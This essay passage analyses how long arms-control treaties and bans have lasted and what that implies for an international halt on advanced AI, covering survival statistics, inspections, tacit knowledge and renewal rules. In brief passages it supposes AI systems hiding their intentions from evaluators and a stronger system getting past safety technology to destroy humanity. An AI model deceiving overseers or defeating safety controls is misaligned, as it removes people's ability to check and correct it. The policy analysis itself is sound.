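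The method of approval may also affect how long an agreement lasts. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko applied survival analysis to 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that treaties, which need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, lasted longer than executive agreements, which do not. He attributes the difference to the greater political effort needed to win Senate approval, which shows other countries that the president is serious. Koremenos objects that he did not account for planned end dates. Many executive agreements in her own sample were designed to last only a short time, so the method of approval may explain less than Nyarko's results suggest.

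Budlong divided 29 arms control agreements into those that had lasted more than 24 years and those that had not, then looked for features that the long-lived ones shared. Surprisingly, agreements without formal verification tended to last. Inspections probably don't shorten a treaty's life, though, since countries need fewer of them when they promise little, and some of the agreements were voluntary understandings between exporters. Most of the exceptions were agreements still in force but less than 24 years old, which she counted as short-lived. Budlong also measured survival, not compliance, so the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success even though the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

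### Why governments limit so few weapons

Countries that could save money by limiting weapons usually don't. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections are often the obstacle. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the lack of limits, because a country could let inspectors go anywhere.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country might build weapons and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, and more thorough if the country could build the weapon quickly or gain a great deal from it. But inspectors also see other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. If they learn too much, the inspecting country may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection deters cheating without revealing too much. Coe and Vaynman prove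 that if these two requirements didn't conflict, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. American agencies were helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him and had placed spies in earlier inspection teams, so Saddam had reason to fear that full access would help them kill him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

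Members of the Washington Naval Treaty could count each other's battleships without inspectors. If spies had a 20% chance each month of noticing a forbidden project, they would almost certainly find a battleship that took three years to build, but would have only a 49% chance of finding a three-month project. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies between the wars. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how few supplies it had.

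In negotiations for the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on a plan in which inspectors watched one missile factory with a sensor that could identify a forbidden missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

AI has many of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with the failure of arms control. Companies, hospitals and armies use the same chips, and inspectors in a data centre might learn commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their MIRI proposal. The chip features they want to develop might do for AI what the sensor did for missiles, if they could show that a chip was not training a forbidden model and reveal nothing else. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using an outside inspector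 who reports only whether a country is complying, though both sides would have to trust that inspector.

### Two biases in the record

The twelve cases in the table are famous ones, not a random sample. The five agreements that collapsed, or expired without a successor, lasted 18 years on average. That average underestimates how long such agreements last because it leaves out the six still in force. Dividing the number of endings by the total years that agreements were in force gives a better estimate. Excluding the DNA pause, which ended because its work was done, there were five endings in about 325 years, or 1.5% a year.

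That estimate counts the Biological Weapons Convention as a survivor. Counting it as a failure from the day it took effect gives six endings in about 273 years, or 2.2% a year. The table shows the chance of lasting for different periods at each rate, assuming that the yearly chance of collapse doesn't change with age.

| How the cases are counted | Collapse rate | 2 years | 30 years | 100 years |
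|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only agreements that ended | 5.4% | 90% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Living agreements included | 1.5% | 97% | 63% | 22% |
| Biological convention counted as failed | 2.2% | 96% | 52% | 11% |

Five endings are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the cases were representative, the true rate of endings could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.6% a year, which would put the chance of a treaty or ban lasting thirty years between 34% and 86%.

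The record also leaves out agreements that governments never reached. Countries tend to sign treaties they think they can keep, so the treaties that exist are probably easier to maintain than the ones that don't. For example, governments never agreed to limit bombers in the 1930s, so nobody knows how long such a limit would have lasted. An AI agreement may be one of these harder cases, in which case the historical rates would be too optimistic.

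A signed agreement may never take effect. Of the 48 arms control agreements on the list from which Budlong took her cases, 19 (40%) did not take effect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, still lacks some of the 44 ratifications it requires. If an AI agreement had the same 60% chance of taking effect and then a 63% chance of lasting thirty years, it would have about a 38% chance of doing both.

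### Features that help an agreement last

Governments find it easiest to give up weapons they don't expect to need. Nixon could renounce biological weapons partly because the United States already had nuclear ones. But the Soviet government judged differently, and governments can change their minds. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they might need landmines. Their withdrawals from the landmine ban took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. AI is useful for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons design, so governments would find it very hard to give up unless their leaders believed that nobody could control the forbidden systems.

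Agreements are also easier to keep when cheating is easy to detect. The Montreal Protocol has an unusual advantage because air samples can reveal illegal production of banned gases almost anywhere, which they cannot do for the training of AI models. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

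Substitutes make bans easier to obey. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Human cloning offers most people little that other fertility treatments don't, and it is dangerous. Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell. The limited benefit and the danger are probably important reasons why countries have refrained from human cloning without a binding worldwide treaty. Existing AI can do some of what stronger AI would do, but a government that wants a decisive advantage or a cure for ageing would find it a poor substitute.

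An agreement between a few parties is easier to negotiate but may leave dangerous rivals outside it. The United States and China could settle most of an AI agreement's terms between them, as Washington and Moscow did for missiles, but they would then have to prevent every other country from building dangerous AI. A few determined people can also break a scientific norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, although most scientists considered such experiments irresponsible.

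An agreement must also be able to change. Members of the Montreal Protocol have tightened its limits several times and added new chemicals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) similarly proposes reviewing the cap at least once a year so that governments can lower it as algorithms improve.

The table scores an AI agreement from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on each feature. The scores are judgements, and a high score on one feature may not make up for a low score on another.

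| Feature | Agreement that had it | Score for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Low military value | Biological Weapons Convention, for the United States | 0 | Stronger AI could transform military power |
| Easy verification | Washington Naval Treaty | 1 | Inspectors can find large data centres but not ideas |
| Good substitutes | Montreal Protocol | 1 | Existing AI meets some needs |
| Few parties | ABM Treaty | 1 | Two countries lead, but all must comply |
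| Room to adjust | Montreal Protocol | 2 | Officials could lower the limits regularly |

### Years, decades and millennia

Some past pauses have lasted longer than one or two years. Bitter rivals kept the nuclear test moratorium for almost three years without inspectors or a signed treaty. The main difficulty with a pause as short as Amodei's would be finishing useful work in time, as the scientists at Asilomar did.

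An agreement could last several decades, but this is far from certain. Six of the cases in the table lasted about thirty years or more, allowing for a shortfall of a few months: the ABM and INF treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the restraint on cloning. Only the restraint on cloning has had no known serious breach, and few people want to do what it forbids. An agreement on the MIRI model would have to last as long as these while denying its members something that many governments and companies want very much.

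No modern agreement is old enough to show whether restraint can last for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues correctly point out that their examples of learning from accidents have not shaped technology for a thousand years. This is weak evidence against lasting restraint, because the accidents are too recent for their effects to have lasted that long. The Hindenburg burned in 1937, and the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

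The restraint on nuclear power seems to be weakening. Two new reactors at an existing plant in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The owner of Three Mile Island announced in 2024 that it would restart the undamaged reactor there to power Microsoft's data centres.

The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limits American and British warships on the Great Lakes, is still in force after 209 years, although the two sides have long been friendly and so have had little reason to break it. Japan's rulers restricted firearms from the early 1600s until the mid-1800s, when foreign warships forced the country to open its ports. The Catholic Church banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but armies largely ignored the ban.

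The record over shorter periods gives a better reason to doubt that an agreement would last a thousand years than the lack of thousand-year examples does. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an agreement needs a collapse rate below 0.07% a year. At 0.5%, the lowest rate that fits the table reasonably well, its chance would be 0.7%, and at 1.5% it would be about one in five million.

Protection might still last for millennia if governments could replace each failed agreement before anyone used the gap to build dangerous AI. If agreements collapsed at a rate of 1.5% a year, replacing nine out of ten in time would give a 22% chance of unbroken protection for a thousand years. An even chance of three thousand years would require replacing more than 98% in time. After the nuclear test moratorium collapsed, the next agreement took two years to come into force, whereas a breakout took less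 than a year in the earlier example of a country with 100,000 chips.

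## Protections that grow stronger or weaker with age

A constant collapse rate, like the 1.5% a year estimated from past agreements, implies that an agreement is as likely to fail in its fiftieth year as in its first. In practice, people may come to take a ban for granted, or they may forget why it exists. A formula that engineers use for the lifetimes of machines allows for such changes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k)

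S(t) is the chance that a protection lasts t years, and τ is the age by which 63% of such protections have collapsed. The collapse rate falls with age if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. In the table, τ is 30 years.

| Age | Strengthens with age (k = 0.5) | Does not change (k = 1) | Weakens with age (k = 2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 years | 56% | 72% | 89% |
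| 30 years | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 100 years | 16% | 3.6% | 0.0015% |
| 1,000 years | 0.3% | practically zero | practically zero |

The protection that weakens with age looks better for the first thirty years, but after a century the one that strengthens is about ten thousand times as likely to still be in place.

The difference is much smaller if the protection is needed only until some work is done and that work might finish early. If the work has the same chance of finishing each year and takes thirty years on average, it finishes before the protection collapses 45% of the time with the strengthening protection and 55% of the time with the weakening one. If it takes three years on average, the figures are 76% and 98%. The direction of change matters most when the protection has to last for many decades and the need for it can't end early.

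A protection may also strengthen too slowly to last. The one in the left-hand column almost always fails within a thousand years, because its yearly collapse rates add up without limit even as they fall. A faster fall can keep the total finite. If the collapse rate starts at 10% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the yearly rates add up to about 2, and the protection has a 14% chance of lasting forever. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by 5% of its value each year, the protection has a 12% chance of lasting fifty years and almost no chance of lasting a hundred.

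### Trust, taboos and people who profit

Inspections can build trust between rivals. Suppose a government initially sees a 50% chance that the other side is cheating, and inspections have a 20% chance each year of exposing a cheater. If inspections find no cheating, the government's estimate falls to about 10% after ten years and about 1% after twenty. As suspicion falls, each side has less reason to prepare for the agreement to collapse.

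Habits may also strengthen protections over time. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hopeful case in which people come to regard research into stronger AI much as they now regard human cloning or eugenics. Students would choose other careers, and investors would stop expecting superintelligence to make them rich. They suggest the end of chattel slavery as a precedent for a ban that people accept after reflection. Opposition to slavery did grow stronger with age, and no government today openly proposes to bring slavery back. But people could see what slavery did to its victims, whereas a successful AI ban would prevent the harm that justified it.

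A ban also gains defenders if people benefit from it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that leaders might ban stronger AI to protect an order that favours them. Companies that sell permitted AI would not have to compete with better products, workers would keep jobs that stronger AI might take, and inspectors would have careers to protect. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss Peter Salib's proposal that existing AI systems might argue for the ban because they would not want to improve themselves. All these groups would have reasons to keep the ban after it stopped being useful.

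### The loss of unused skills

A halt becomes harder to break if people forget how to do the forbidden work. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi, considers whether this could happen with nuclear weapons. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they usually learn by practice or from someone who already has it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. Tacit knowledge is lost if the people who have it die without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that after a break of perhaps two generations, weapons builders would in a sense have to reinvent nuclear weapons, even if they had the old diagrams.

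The evidence comes partly from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff and partly from history. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered around 3,000, largely because turning known physics into a bomb raised so many practical problems. The spy Klaus Fuchs then gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make it. They spent much of that effort on producing plutonium, so missing skills explain only some of the delay.

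MacKenzie and Spinardi add three qualifications. Later builders would know that the weapons work, they could learn related skills in the nuclear power industry, and a crude bomb might need less skill than the ones governments have built.

AI skills would probably fade less completely. Anyone who keeps a copy of a program or a trained model can run it decades later, and permitted AI work would keep many related skills alive. Existing AI systems that can do research might also preserve abilities that people had lost. But if a halt began before anyone built superintelligence, later developers would be unsure whether it was possible.

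Training a very large model also takes judgement, for example about why a run is going wrong or which small experiments to trust. A few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. If there are 300 of them, and a tenth of those remaining retire or fall out of practice each year without being replaced, about 13 will be left after thirty years.

The loss of tacit knowledge would give inspectors more time. In the earlier example of a country that seizes 100,000 chips, better algorithms soon cut the breakout time to less than five months. If the country first had to spend two years training its staff, the breakout would take more than two years, however efficient algorithms became. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction and think intelligence agencies might detect an attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons before it succeeded.

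This kind of decay depends on how much a halt stops. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. An AI halt that left chip factories running and research teams together would not get much stronger with time.

### What wears a halt down

People who never see a danger may stop fearing it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI. Ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, and they propose "accident leveraging", or trying to use an accident or a near miss to build support for a ban. They do not recommend letting accidents happen, since prevention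 avoids real harm and any one accident may do little to bring about a ban.

The same forgetting could weaken a ban already in force. MacKenzie observes that after hundreds or thousands of hours of flawless automated flight, pilots may trust the equipment too much and stop checking other information. Some computer scientists call this the "Titanic effect", meaning that the safer people believe a system is, the worse its accidents are. Inspectors who have found nothing for twenty years may become careless too. If their chance of exposing a cheat fell from 20% a year to 2%, ten more years without a discovery would be very weak evidence of honesty, but governments might still treat them as strong evidence.

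Exceptions can weaken a ban without anyone deciding to end it. A hospital might ask for one to build a better diagnostic model, and a defence ministry might ask for one to find out what its enemies could build. The people who benefited from each exception would then lobby to keep it. If officials raised the training limit by 20% at each three-yearly review, it would be about six times as high after thirty years.

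Regulators may come to depend on those they regulate, especially if few outsiders understand the technology. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI inspectorate might similarly rely on developers to explain which experiments are dangerous. During a long halt, its staff might instead become biased towards keeping the ban, because their jobs would depend on it.

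Secret work can make a ban look strongest just before it fails. If a hidden project needs ten years and inspectors have a 5% chance of finding it each year, it has a 60% chance of being completed. Because the project cannot end the ban until it is finished, the collapse rate stays near zero for a decade and then rises abruptly, an extreme version of the right-hand column in the first table.

### Whether a ban has to be an equilibrium

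Cappelen and colleagues want a ban to last for thousands of years, so they require it to be an equilibrium. They argue that neither harmless AI nor safe oversight meets this standard. If developers built very intelligent systems that had no interest in people and left the Earth, nobody would be hurt, so nobody would have a new reason to stop. The developers would have nothing to sell, so they would return to work on systems they could exploit. Safe oversight fails because developers will eventually give up some control in exchange for more power.

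This argument is convincing if developers remain free to try again. But a world with safe AI could forbid them from going further. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that this would be another ban, which would need its own equilibrium.

Such a ban might still be easier to keep than one adopted today, because people would already have many of the benefits they wanted from AI. In the earlier repeated game with T at 11, if safe AI raised the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 6, the weight a country must give to next year's payoffs would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. It is uncertain whether safe AI would satisfy people that much, since developers have not been content with the systems they already have.

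A ban can also stop being an equilibrium. The parties may have good reason to keep it for the first ten years, then lose that reason as the reward for cheating grows. Even while the reason lasts, the ban may be too fragile to survive a small shock. It can recover from a minor breach if the other parties respond with closer inspections, but may end if they respond by leaving.

The parties to a temporary ban need a reason to keep it only until it ends, not for thousands of years, but a known end date makes this harder. In the final year, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so each gains by cheating. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

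An uncertain end avoids this problem. If the ban has a 10% chance of ending each year, a country that would otherwise give next year a weight of 0.95 effectively gives it a weight of about 0.86, still above the required 0.8. The members could strengthen the incentive by agreeing to share the AI built after the ban only with countries that had kept it.

### Why survivors look durable

Old agreements may look durable even if age has not strengthened them. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that the highest-risk members of a group tend to drop out first, so the pattern for the whole group differs from the pattern for any individual.

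Suppose that half of all bans have a 10% chance of collapsing each year and the other half have a 1% chance. In the first year, 5.5% of the bans collapse. After twenty years, most of the fragile bans have collapsed, and the survivors collapse at a rate of 2.2% a year. After fifty years the rate is 1.1%, although no ban has become stronger.

Selection can even hide the fact that every protection is weakening. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026), a study of mortality in old age, notes that a group's death rate could in principle fall while every member's own risk rises. Suppose half of a group of bans start with a collapse rate of 20% a year and half with 1%, and every ban's rate rises by 2% of its value each year. After twenty years, the average rate among surviving bans has fallen from 10.5% to about 1.8%, even though each ban's own rate has risen by about half.

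A ban's survival is still evidence that it is durable. In the example with unchanging rates, a ban that has lasted twenty years has an 87% chance of being the durable kind, up from 50% at the start. But its age does not show that time made it stronger, or that its collapse rate will keep falling. Better evidence would come from changes within the ban, such as whether inspectors still find violations quickly and whether exceptions are multiplying.

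### A halt that outlives its purpose

A very durable ban might last too long. In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. A government might intend such a long delay from the start, or regulators might make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. Governments might also keep extending a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended operations at its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, then decided to phase out nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023.

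Barnett thinks an AI pause would naturally be extended. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is not hiding its intentions, so a requirement to prove safety might go unmet for decades. Overhang would also grow in the meantime, making the pause more frightening to lift. The delay could deprive people of cures and wealth and leave them exposed to other disasters for longer.

He also argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because chips and algorithms would become cheap enough to put dangerous AI within reach of many people. He thinks that even if a ban on chip production raised the price of computing elevenfold, continued progress might cancel the increase in about a decade. The distrust such a state created might outlast the pause, much as communist rule still influences politics in eastern Germany.

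A halt could be hard to maintain and still carry a risk of never ending. Halts with weak enforcement would tend to collapse early, so those that lasted for generations would mostly have powerful enforcers and loyal supporters, which would also make them the hardest to lift.

Defenders of a pause reply that a realistic global halt would have no fixed length and would end once the world agreed that AI was safe, or agreed to accept the risk. Some also think governments would abandon the pause before they accepted a police state. These are reasons to think a permanent halt is less likely, but agreement might still come long after the danger had passed. Suppose AI is safe, and each government with a veto has an independent 80% chance of accepting this at each review, held every three years. If two governments have vetoes, the average wait until both accept at the same review is about five years.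 If ten do, the average wait is 28 years, and at a background risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe during that time is roughly 5%.

In its first few decades, an AI halt would probably be more likely to end too early than too late, because many companies and governments would want to resume AI development. After two generations, there might be no AI industry left to push for ending the halt, and it could become more likely to end too late than too early.

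### Rules that renew themselves

Scheduled reviews can help with both problems if members choose the right default. If a ban lapses unless members renew it every five years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the ban has a 59% chance of lasting thirty years. If it continues unless everyone agrees to end it, it may last too long. Governments could set different defaults for different parts of an agreement. The ban on superintelligence could continue by default, while limits on particular uses or kinds of research would lapse unless members renewed them, so restrictions that mainly protected someone's profits would need fresh votes to continue.

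Automatic tightening could stop a compute cap from weakening when members are deadlocked. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a rule could cut the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations by two-thirds each year unless members voted otherwise. But if efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, the cap would be 32 times too high after five years.

An agency could correct the rule by having a monitored team measure each year how little compute it needs to reach a fixed test score. The agency would have to keep the team's methods secret, because they would help anyone breaking the ban. After about six years, the threefold rule would lower the cap to what a home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could do in a year, so other protections would then have to replace automatic tightening.

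Written exit tests would give members something to work towards and make it harder for officials to prolong a ban out of habit. The tests would need revision as AI changed, and people would need the skill to carry them out. But skills decline during a halt, and safety researchers and examiners can lose their judgement too.

Weapons designers had a similar experience during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61. Some senior staff left, and people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that those who remained began to trust their computer programs too much. A later test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. In 1993, a participant in a discussion at Los Alamos warned that after a test ban there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

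After a long AI halt, examiners who had never trained an advanced model might be as willing to certify one as experienced examiners would be. A small international group could keep examiners in practice by continuing to train models below the cap and hiding faults in some of them for the examiners to find. These exercises might also remind governments why the halt existed. But the group would include some of the people best able to help a country violate the halt, so inspectors would have to watch it closely.
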